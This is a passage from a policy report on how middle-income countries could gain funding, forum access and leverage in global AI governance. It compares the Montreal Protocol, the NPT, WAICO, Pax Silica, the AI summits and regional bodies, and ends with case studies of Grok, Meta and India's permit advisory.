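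Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each half of the committee as well as two-thirds overall. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate can ask the other members to consider its case before they treat it as a violator.

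China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member state did. The fund has spent more than $4 billion, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals. The money helped, but so did members' restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty and the substitutes that industry found. The money did not guarantee compliance, however. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

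#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, some members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear-armed members also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

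Nobody set how much help members would receive. Countries with nuclear industries decide what to sell and to whom, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance depends on voluntary contributions. Some members gained a great deal. Mexico built a nuclear power station with American reactors, and the agency has helped many poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer.

The terms became less generous after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries formed a group that restricted exports, including to treaty members. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, even though India had never signed the treaty. Developing countries that had kept their promises could reasonably ask what they had gained. North Korea exposed another weakness when it announced its withdrawal from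 the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

#### What differs for AI

| | Montreal Protocol's fund | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Proposed UN fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Richer members, on a fixed scale | Suppliers and voluntary donors | Voluntary donors |
| Amount of help | Negotiated every three years | Never fixed | $1 billion to $3 billion suggested |
| What recipients owe | An end to listed chemicals | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | Perhaps capacity milestones |
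| Who decides | Developed and developing members equally | Mostly the suppliers | Donors, UN bodies, recipients and others |

An AI agreement would lack some advantages that both treaties had. Chemists can measure CFCs in the air, and nuclear inspectors can check whether uranium is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The Montreal Protocol also had a clear end point for each chemical, but AI developers keep producing new capabilities that need new tests. No global treaty yet sets AI safety duties that a fund could help countries meet.

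Incremental cost could still be a useful concept. A health ministry that buys an AI system would pay for the software and computers anyway. Safety would add the cost of a local test set, nurses to check answers and an outside audit. An international fund could cover those extra costs without deciding which country deserves a data centre. Donors could clearly see how their money supports safety, but recipients would get much less than they have asked for.

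The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wants the Global Dialogue to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities". It bases this on solidarity and on the lasting harm that the digital economy has done to the Global South. In climate negotiations, the phrase means that all states have duties but richer ones have heavier ones. The Montreal Protocol applied the same idea by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to help cover their costs.

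Middle-income countries have good reason to prefer the Montreal terms to the nuclear ones. Under the Montreal terms, they would know what richer states owed, have equal votes on spending and be able to cite missing funding if they fell behind. A promise modelled on the nuclear terms, of access to AI "to the fullest possible extent", would let American and Chinese suppliers decide how much access to give.

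### Whether private investment deepens dependence

Even a generous agreement could leave recipients dependent on the companies that already dominate AI. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, makes this case against the UN's whole approach. The argument has four steps:

1. A few companies control most of the computing power and the leading models.
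2. Most countries cannot build AI infrastructure without private investment or donated services.
3. Even data centres that local companies own may rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.
4. Spreading AI in this way therefore brings the same companies more customers and gives them more control.

McNeil accepts that the UN cannot force companies to give up control, but objects that the UN panel's July report condemned concentration while treating exclusion from the AI economy as the main problem. McNeil thinks the UN has confused helping more countries to join that economy with reducing the power of its largest companies.

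The UN's plan for its fund gives McNeil better evidence than the panel's report does. The plan suggests that companies could offer services at cost, or below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Its conclusion also describes neglected regions as future "new markets". A university that receives free cloud services for a year may build everything on one company's software. When the year ends, it must pay the full price or spend time and money moving to another provider.

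The best reply to McNeil is in the panel's November brief, although the panel did not write it as one. A country that adapts an open-weight model with local data does not depend on one company's closed model, and it keeps the data, test sets and trained people if it later changes supplier. Xinhua quotes the panel as calling this a way of "enabling sovereign AI".

A country that refused investment would still depend on foreign AI products. About one in six working-age people in the Global South already use generative AI, and most of them started without a UN programme. If their government has no testers or local data, they will use the same foreign products with less protection.

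The reply is more convincing for models than for computing power. A ministry that rents computing power may well rent it from Amazon or Microsoft, and one that buys its own will probably buy Nvidia chips. Open-weight models also exist only because their developers choose to publish them. McNeil is therefore right that capacity-building will not break up the market, but wrong that it must deepen dependence.

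The result depends largely on what the money buys. A fund could pay first for data, test sets and staff, and accept donated computing only where the recipient can move its work to another supplier. It could also pay recipients in cash so they can choose between suppliers. The UN report proposes that the fund publish its contributions and decisions and limit the influence of commercial interests, but it does not require that recipients be able to switch suppliers, so they would need to add that condition before accepting free credits.

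## Designs for other international bodies

The UN panel only assesses research, so governments need another forum to agree on conditions for donated computing power or on a common test for chatbots. By late 2026 there was a UN forum open to every state, a new organisation in Shanghai, an American partnership on supply chains, a series of summits and several regional bodies. Researchers and politicians had also proposed coalitions of middle powers without the United States and China.

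### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss cooperation and share experience. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the UN panel.

During the 2025 negotiations, the G77 proposed a Dialogue with two tracks, one for governments and one for other participants. In January 2026 it again asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcome. The programme included a separate high-level segment for governments, a plenary for all participants, four thematic discussions and a presentation by the UN panel. Governments therefore got separate speaking time but no separate process for preparing decisions.

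Some of the G77's requests were about being able to take part and be heard. In April it pointed out that many of its delegations are small and urged the co-chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions. A delegation of two can follow only one session properly if its members also have to meet other governments and report home. The G77 also wanted a longer governmental segment, and asked whether there would be interpretation and how delegations could register to speak.

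According to the UN, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so at least 30 of the UN's 193 member states did not attend. Other counts are slightly higher. EJIL: Talk! gives nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. CADE reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government attended.

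Nobody negotiated a treaty or a declaration in Geneva. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary afterwards. On the UN Innovation Network's website, they list four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Unequal capacity affects which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
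- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

The co-chairs worded the four areas of convergence themselves, so the list is not evidence that governments would sign it. It includes human rights, which the G77's joint statement in Geneva had left out. The G77 had wanted the Dialogue to discuss the UN's "central role" in governing AI, but the co-chairs called the UN only a "convening platform". According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, Guterres had named four priorities in Geneva (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency). Red lines are not on the co-chairs' list.

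Many governments asked for some coordination of rules, but EJIL: Talk! found very little in their statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

At a private discussion Brookings held later that month, several participants took a "glass-half-full" view of the meeting. More than one thought it had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to influence global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and saw no clear path to action. Both views are reasonable, since a minister from a country outside every earlier initiative could speak to the whole UN membership but could not take part in deciding anything.

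One remedy would be to give the meetings a sequence of tasks. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a UN-centred roadmap that would turn the main priorities into steps. Participants in the Dialogue could then identify one year which safety tests countries need, and check the next year whether anyone had built them.

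The Dialogue may not last many years, because the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, although the UN panel's members serve until 2029. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair that session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It coincides with the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, when governments could extend the Dialogue. If they do not, the panel will continue to write annual reports, but governments will no longer have the meeting intended for discussing them.

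### China's organisation and the American alternative

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered. Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

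Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam soon followed, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the first 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

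Most of the 37 signatories are middle-income countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Russia, Oman and Brunei are high-income. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories have nearly half of the world's people and territory. They have about two-fifths of the world's people by current population figures, and China accounts for more than 40 per cent of that share.

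Some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO as being for show, with few high-level signatories and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the 29 original signatories are African, a figure also given in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Whether the participants were right that WAICO offered no clear commitments depends on what the agreement contains.

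**The founding agreement.** Russia's foreign ministry has published the text. Anna Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes its main terms:

- Any state may join, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI.
- Each member has one vote in a council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority.
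- A secretariat is the only other permanent organ.
- Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.
- Members pay annual dues, and the council may also accept voluntary money from states, companies and individuals.

By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 states could block it. The African signatories could block a decision if they voted together, but China could not do so alone. On paper, this gives developing countries more control than they have over the UN panel, whose findings no group of states can vote on.

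An equal vote gives a WAICO member less influence if another member prepares the decisions. China hosts the organization's headquarters and keeps the official record of its treaty. The treaty calls for regional balance in the secretariat and in the choice of the council's chair, but sets no fixed rotation. WAICO intends to help align technical standards but has no permanent body of independent scientists, so a member with few experts would depend on the secretariat, or on China, to explain what a proposed standard would do.

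Sytnik also points out that the agreement does not limit any one donor's share of the budget or require a public register of contributions. The council would have to approve voluntary contributions, but a poor member is unlikely to refuse a project that China has offered to pay for. The UN panel's mandate, by contrast, requires donors to make their contributions public.

WAICO's three priorities, according to SESEC, are building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI governance. Matching could save a ministry months of searching, but China is the only signatory with leading frontier developers, so much of the supply would probably come from Chinese companies. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead signatories to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

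The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that such influence would not require formal power. China has promised developing countries AI application centres, 5,000 training places, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 states. Officials who learn to use AI on Chinese systems may well buy more of them. The help, including flood warnings, would still be useful to the countries that receive it.

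A government can get some of China's help without joining, because anyone can download China's open models. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by publishing these models than through diplomacy. Membership mainly adds the training, the joint projects and the vote.

It is unclear how much of the organisation was working by December 2026. Many signatories had not yet ratified the agreement when Sytnik wrote, and as of August WAICO had not settled its leadership. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but this may apply only to Russia.

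The United States leads **Pax Silica**, a partnership it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Partners sign a non-binding declaration. The State Department has offered to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot project to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

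Pax Silica is no clearer than WAICO about what members will receive. Brookings reports concerns that it has no public framework or roadmap. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after Washington's restrictions earlier in the year, but the declaration is non-binding and cannot give them that reassurance.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. WAICO's rules allow this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. The warning was still a draft when she wrote. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, was still considering an invitation from WAICO, and Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer.

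China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO too in November 2026, ahead of a Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The US administration rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to accept. Sytnik raises the possibility that China might use WAICO as a bargaining chip in its dealings with Washington. In that case, the smaller members would have helped strengthen China's position in talks they could not attend.

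### The AI summits after Delhi

The AI summits have no treaty, permanent membership or headquarters. A host government chooses whom to invite, pays for most of the event and tries to persuade the guests to sign a declaration. This has let the series grow quickly. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 had 29 signatories, including the European Union. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi (Narayanan and Danish, 2026, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, South Centre).

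The United States and China both signed in Delhi, which neither Shanghai nor Washington has achieved with its own organisation. The price was a voluntary text. It has seven themes, which India called *chakras*, ranging from wider access to AI resources to AI for science. The signatories also "took note" of several products of the summit's working groups, an expression diplomats use when they acknowledge something without promising to carry it out. They include:

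- a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources
- a Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another
- a Trusted AI Commons, for sharing tests, tools and good practice
- a network of scientific institutions that use AI

Narayanan and Danish describe no budget, permanent staff or governing council for any of these. The Trusted AI Commons could be the most useful to a regulator with few testers, but its collection of tests will go out of date unless someone keeps adding to it after the Indian officials who organised the summit have moved to other work.

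At the Delhi summit, AI companies promised to help show how people use AI and to strengthen testing in many languages and local settings. If they kept the second promise, a health ministry could ask its supplier for test results in Luo. The summit has no means of checking, so the companies are expected to report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began in the G7. A pledge meant to benefit the Global South therefore depends partly on a scheme that rich countries designed. Brookings notes that G7 leaders did not mention the scheme in their June 2026 summit texts, although their officials had updated it in May.

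#### A proposal for two tracks

As the summits grew, they also lost their focus. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, saw this risk before the Paris summit. They argued that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable AI systems, and proposed two tracks to protect that subject:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders | Uses of AI in the public interest and wider effects on society |
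| Participants | A core group of countries and leading AI companies | A broader set of countries |
| How they get in | Criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation | Invitation by the host, or a proposal from a Track 1 committee |
| Who sets the agenda | Track 1 countries | The host |
| May host a summit | Yes | No |

The G77's plan for the Global Dialogue also had two tracks, but it would have put all governments in the more influential one. Velasco and colleagues would put companies and a few governments in theirs.

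Their reasons are sound but limited. Thirty governments can discuss unreleased models in more detail than 92 can, and an agreement that binds frontier developers must include the states where those developers work. They also suggest a small permanent team and regular meetings between summits, which would help preserve work such as the Trusted AI Commons.

The proposal's weakness is that Track 1 countries would discuss how to make regulations converge without Track 2 countries, which would later feel the effects in the products they buy. China would certainly qualify for Track 1, and India probably would, because of its talent. Rwanda and Peru would not, and could not host a summit unless they met the criteria. The proposal would also give leading companies a place in discussions that most governments could not attend. Two of the co-authors work for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that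 would benefit, though the paper notes that its 30 authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

A different entry rule would remove much of the problem. Track 1 could reserve seats for countries that mainly use AI, elected by their regions, so that the core group includes people who know how a frontier model performs in a clinic without reliable internet. Alternatively, Track 1 could send its drafts to all participants for comment before adopting them. Either change would slow the work, but far less than including all 92 governments in Track 1.

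### Regional bodies

Regional organisations have an advantage for small states because neighbours often share languages, markets and problems. Much of these organisations' work on AI is still at the planning stage.

| Region | In place | Announced or at an early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Continental strategy of 2024 | Africa AI Council; $60 billion fund |
| South-East Asia | Voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics; shared language models | ASEAN AI Safety Network |
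| Latin America and the Caribbean | Ministerial declarations; the shared model Latam-GPT | A regional intergovernmental council |

**Africa.** The African Union's AI strategy does not bind its 55 members. Smart Africa, a separate alliance of governments that promotes digital technology, announced the Africa AI Council at the Kigali summit in April 2025 to coordinate policy and investment. The two organisations could work well together, with the African Union providing political authority and Smart Africa running projects, but ministries now have two continental bodies to follow.

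**South-East Asia.** ASEAN, the region's association of states, published a voluntary guide to AI governance for companies and governments in 2024. In October 2025 its leaders agreed to set up an AI safety network, which Malaysia had promoted. The network could help Laos or Cambodia learn from Singapore, the only ASEAN member in the international network of safety institutes. How useful the ASEAN network becomes will depend on whether it employs testers or only holds meetings.

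Southeast Asian countries already share some technology. Singapore leads Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, a family of language models built by adapting open models to the region's languages. Digital Watch records that Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House praised the project at the Delhi summit. Singapore's neighbours get better tools without paying for training, but they have less say in the next version than they would if they jointly owned the model.

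**Latin America and the Caribbean.** Ministers and officials adopted a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in 2023 and a second, with a roadmap, in Montevideo in 2024. They have discussed a permanent regional council since the first meeting. Practical work has gone faster. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, an open language model that institutions across the region helped build and that Chile launched in February 2026.

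The rivalry between the United States and China makes a common position harder to reach. Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026. No country in the region has done both. Neither group prevents its members from working together on Latam-GPT, but if a regional council tried to recommend a technical standard, half its members might already have committed to cooperating with other partners.

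Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed the WAICO agreement. Seven of the 11 BRICS members have also signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik notes that when BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO. She thinks India might join if WAICO proved truly multilateral, but India itself also wants to speak for the Global South.

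### Coalitions without the United States and China

Proposals for middle-power coalitions assume that neither of the two leading AI powers will protect other countries' interests. They differ in what members would do together, and this largely determines which countries could join.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known political appeal for middle powers to act together, at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working on AI with "like-minded democracies" so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres). He was describing an approach to foreign policy, so there is no membership list. A coalition of democracies could include Brazil and South Africa but would leave out Viet Nam, and governments would disagree about whether several other countries qualified.

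Two groups of researchers published more specific plans in November 2025. One group, which included Yoshua Bengio, proposed that countries other than the two AI leaders pool money, computing power and talent to develop advanced AI jointly. The other proposed that middle powers agree to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and pressure states that tried to build it.

Joint development would favour countries that can pay. If ten countries contributed $100 million each, they could cover the projected $1 billion cost of training a single leading model in 2027. A $100 million share is small for Germany or South Korea, but for Ghana it would equal two-fifths of the cost of its planned national AI centre. Middle-income states could contribute data, engineers or cheap electricity instead, but they would have to agree in advance how many votes those contributions would earn.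 Otherwise they might only switch from being customers of an American model to being customers of a Canadian and European one.

Wilkinson's idea of a coalition suits them better, because she starts with countries that are short of resources. These countries might agree on common rules for data or share computing power. In her account of how such a group could grow, Digital Watch records roughly these steps:

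1. A few states choose a mechanism they can all trust, even if they do not share the same values.
2. One state champions it.
3. Industry associations, developers and leading AI companies add their support.
4. The group takes the mechanism to a larger multilateral forum.

Her suggested subjects include checks built into chips and collecting anonymised data on how people use AI. A common procurement clause for health ministries would also fit. Kenya could champion it and bring it to the Global Dialogue once five countries had tried it.

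Countries would find it harder to share computers than to adopt a common clause. At the same session, the president of Nasscom, India's software industry association, recommended shared clusters and credits from cloud companies for developing economies. Relying on credits would involve the large American companies again. Even a cluster that the members owned would probably run on Nvidia chips, so a coalition that excluded the United States from its meetings could still need American export licences.

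Middle-income countries take part in existing groups more often as guests than as members. According to Brookings, France involved India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea throughout the discussions at the G7 summit it hosted in June 2026. As guests, they could speak, but the next host does not have to invite them.

### The designs compared

The row on middle-power coalitions describes proposals. All the others describe bodies or meetings that exist, at least on paper.

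| Body | Who may join | What it does | Authority | Who pays | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN members; companies and civil society take part | Discusses AI governance | None; the co-chairs write a summary | UN and voluntary donors | Open to both; the United States sent working-level officials |
| WAICO | Any state | Training, joint projects, matching buyers and suppliers, work on standards | Council with one vote per member; no compulsory arbitration | Members' dues and voluntary contributions | China hosts it; the United States has not joined |
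| Pax Silica | Partners that sign its declaration | Cooperation on chips, AI and mineral supply chains | Non-binding | Mainly the United States | The United States leads it; China is outside |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Declarations, company pledges, voluntary platforms | Non-binding | Mainly the host | Both signed in Delhi |
| Regional bodies | States of the region | Strategies, guides, shared models | Mostly voluntary | Members and outside donors | Neither is a member |
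| Middle-power coalitions | Depends on the proposal | Shared rules or computing, joint development, or limits on AI | None yet | Their members | Both excluded |

The bodies with the widest participation have the least authority, because the United States and China attend only where nobody can outvote them. WAICO's council can outvote individual members, but the United States has not joined. None of these bodies can impose requirements on frontier developers.

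### Whether many forums help weak states

A weak state may gain from having many forums. If one body ignores its request, the state can take it to another. Rival hosts also have to offer something, so China promises training places and the United States pays for a shipping project. A small group can also act without waiting for 193 governments. On this view, a single world organisation for AI would be worse, since a country that disliked its rules or its donors would have nowhere else to go.

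Kenya has used this freedom well. It negotiated for the G77 on the UN panel, belongs to the network of safety institutes, took part in the G7 discussions in France and signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan went further by joining both the Chinese and the American groups. Bangladesh was more cautious and became an observer, which lets it learn what WAICO offers without committing itself.

But countries need people to attend the meetings, which can overlap. In July 2026, three events overlapped in Geneva: the Global Dialogue (6–7 July), a forum on the information society (6–10 July) and the ITU's AI for Good summit (7–10 July). Together they amounted to 11 days of meetings in five calendar days. A country with one expert could cover at most five of the 11, and on 7 July it had to choose between all three events. The Shanghai conference opened a week later.

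New bodies keep adding to the workload. The president of Rwanda, the head of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission that same month. According to Brookings, it has about 44 members, including leaders of Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Togo also signed the WAICO agreement four weeks later. A small government may have to rely on the same two or three officials to prepare for all of these bodies, whereas a large company can assign a separate team to each.

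Narayanan and Danish similarly complain that forums have overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches to regulation, and that in some cases their results have sidelined developing countries' priorities. They want the UN panel and the Global Dialogue to bring together the results of the different processes.

In 2007 the scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs made a broader case against multiplying international bodies. They argued that powerful states prefer many narrow institutions because these make it harder for weak states to trade support on one issue for help on another. AI governance increasingly fits this pattern. A network with one middle-income member develops safety tests, Pax Silica deals with chips, and WAICO offers training. The G77 might support safety rules in return for computing power and money, but none of these bodies covers both the rules and the resources.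 The Global Dialogue covers both, but it cannot conclude an agreement.

A choice of forums also favours powerful countries because they can create new ones. When the United States disliked the UN process, it sent working-level officials to Geneva and held its own summit in Washington, which Lesotho could not have done. If the United States carries out its draft warning, countries will also have less freedom to join several groups. Kazakhstan might get an exception because it has minerals that both powers want, but a country with less to offer would have to pick a side.

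Competition among donors helps countries that want training, software or money, since they can accept several offers and need few diplomats to do it. Attendance matters more when bodies write rules, because a country that misses the meeting where a test procedure is written may have to follow it for years. Middle-income countries therefore have good reason to accept help from many bodies but concentrate their negotiators on a few.

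Some of the cost can also be reduced. The UN has scheduled the 2027 Dialogue back-to-back with its annual forum on science and technology, so one trip will cover both. Neighbouring countries could share experts and take turns attending, as long as they agreed on instructions beforehand. The African Union has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023, which gives countries that could never join alone an indirect voice there. A regional seat in Track 1 of the AI summits or in the network of safety institutes would work the same way, although Kenya and South Africa are strong enough to negotiate for themselves and might prefer their own seats.

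## What leverage middle-income states have

A seat in a forum gives a government a voice, the chance to state its position on record. Leverage is the ability to change what a developer or a great power does. In September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. That is a large gain in voice, but only a change in a company's or government's behavior would show leverage.

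A threat works on a company if the company expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. The expected loss is the chance that the state carries out the threat, multiplied by what the company would then lose. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in a country and sees a 40 per cent chance of losing a year's business there. Its expected loss is $20 million (0.4 × $50 million). It would pay $5 million for a filter that the government demands, but it would not accept a delay to its next model that cost $500 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

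The chance that a state's threat to switch off a company's model will work depends partly on how much the state would harm itself by carrying it out. A government whose hospitals run on the model will hesitate to switch it off, and the company knows that.

### Where leverage could come from

Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly. The G77 can use its majority there to create institutions and set their mandates, and it was on the winning side when the Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2. But the Assembly cannot bind companies. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that states made commitments of their own in the Global Digital Compact but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Developers would have reason to worry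 about an Assembly vote only if the winning states also wrote the result into their own laws or contracts.

Companies care more about access to large markets than to small ones. A regulator can attach conditions to sales and fine or exclude a company that ignores them. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil each have more than 200 million people, but many of them pay nothing for AI. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called India the company's second-largest market, and that November OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its cheaper paid plan. Losing India would therefore hurt the company's growth more than its present income. A regulator's threat to exclude a company is credible if the regulator has clear legal powers and customers can switch to another product.

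Even a small state can also order internet providers to block a service, often within days. The threat is most credible against a chatbot that people can easily replace. Determined users can get around a block with software that makes them appear to be abroad, and it does not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Some middle-income countries have minerals that chipmakers and power companies need. President Lula told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that buyers of Brazil's critical minerals would have to process them in Brazil, transfer technology and supply the country's strategic industries (Veja, *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*). Brazil has the second-largest known reserves of rare earths after China, but mines very little. A threat to withhold minerals is credible only if buyers can't soon find them elsewhere. China met that condition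 in 2025, when its limits on rare-earth exports helped it win a trade truce with the United States. Brazil would need mines and refineries before it could make a credible threat. Even then, a country could more easily use minerals to win factories than AI safety tests, because the buyers are mostly manufacturers, not AI developers.

Countries with spare electricity and land, such as Malaysia and Brazil, can refuse permits for data centres or attach conditions. A company can choose another country before construction, but it cannot move a finished building, so the host can then ask for more. Economists call this shift the "obsolescing bargain". Even then, the company can move computing work abroad and cancel its next site. The United States also has leverage over the hosts, because it licenses exports of American AI chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting these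 chips, after Washington had complained that they were reaching China.

Skilled workers have some leverage, but they give their governments little. India could not stop its engineers from joining American companies without harming the engineers and losing the money they send home. Companies can easily move less specialised work to other countries. In March 2024 Remotasks, a data-labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya. A threat to withhold labour would be credible only if several countries that supply the same kind of workers acted together.

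Ministries that buy AI can put the same conditions in their contracts. The supplier will take these seriously if the ministries have pooled a large enough budget, have a rival bidder and are prepared not to sign. Buyers can evidently use procurement to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them. Brookings reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

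### Three attempts to change what companies do

#### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People had used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia announced its block on 10 January. Malaysia followed on 11 January and appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*).

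Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Indonesia had also restored access, but Indonesian officials announced their decision only around 1 February. They restored access "conditionally", after X, the social network that carries Grok, had committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. They also threatened another suspension if they found violations, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*.

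This was leverage, because the company made promises in order to get back into the market. The demand was easy to meet, the governments lost little by blocking one chatbot among many, and few people would publicly defend the images. But X had other reasons to act besides the two governments' pressure, since the European Union opened an inquiry in the same month. A written promise is also weaker evidence of change than a test of whether Grok still produces such images.

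The remedy may also have been local. xAI told the Philippines, which had blocked Grok as well, that it would modify the chatbot to suit the local market and exclude all pornography. A company can make such changes for one country without changing how it trains or tests its models for the rest of the world.

#### Meta in Brazil

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts on Facebook and Instagram to train AI. The authority objected that Meta had not explained the practice clearly, had made it too hard to refuse, and had not protected children's data. It set a fine of 50,000 reais (then about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply, which was less than Meta's worldwide revenue in two seconds.

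Meta responded in mid-July by withdrawing its generative AI features from Brazil, which put some pressure on the authority. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simpler way to object. Meta still could not use the data of people under 18. It launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October.

Brazil won better terms for its users, and Meta kept most of the data. Meta had far more to lose from a long legal dispute in a country where it had over 100 million users than from the fine, which can't explain the result. It had also paused a similar plan in the European Union a few weeks earlier at the Irish regulator's request, so Brazil was asking for protections that Meta was already discussing elsewhere.

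#### India's permit requirement

India tried something more ambitious and failed. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indians. Google's Gemini had recently given an answer about Prime Minister Modi that angered ministers. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the minister responsible soon said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with one that required labels on unreliable models but no permission.

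India has a far larger market than Malaysia, so market size does not explain the difference. India's ministry had issued an advisory with a doubtful legal basis, and no office was ready to examine the models. Enforcing the advisory would also have hurt India by delaying its own companies. Malaysia, by contrast, had a specific complaint about one product and a regulator that could act on it immediately.

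### Speeches and agreements in September 2026

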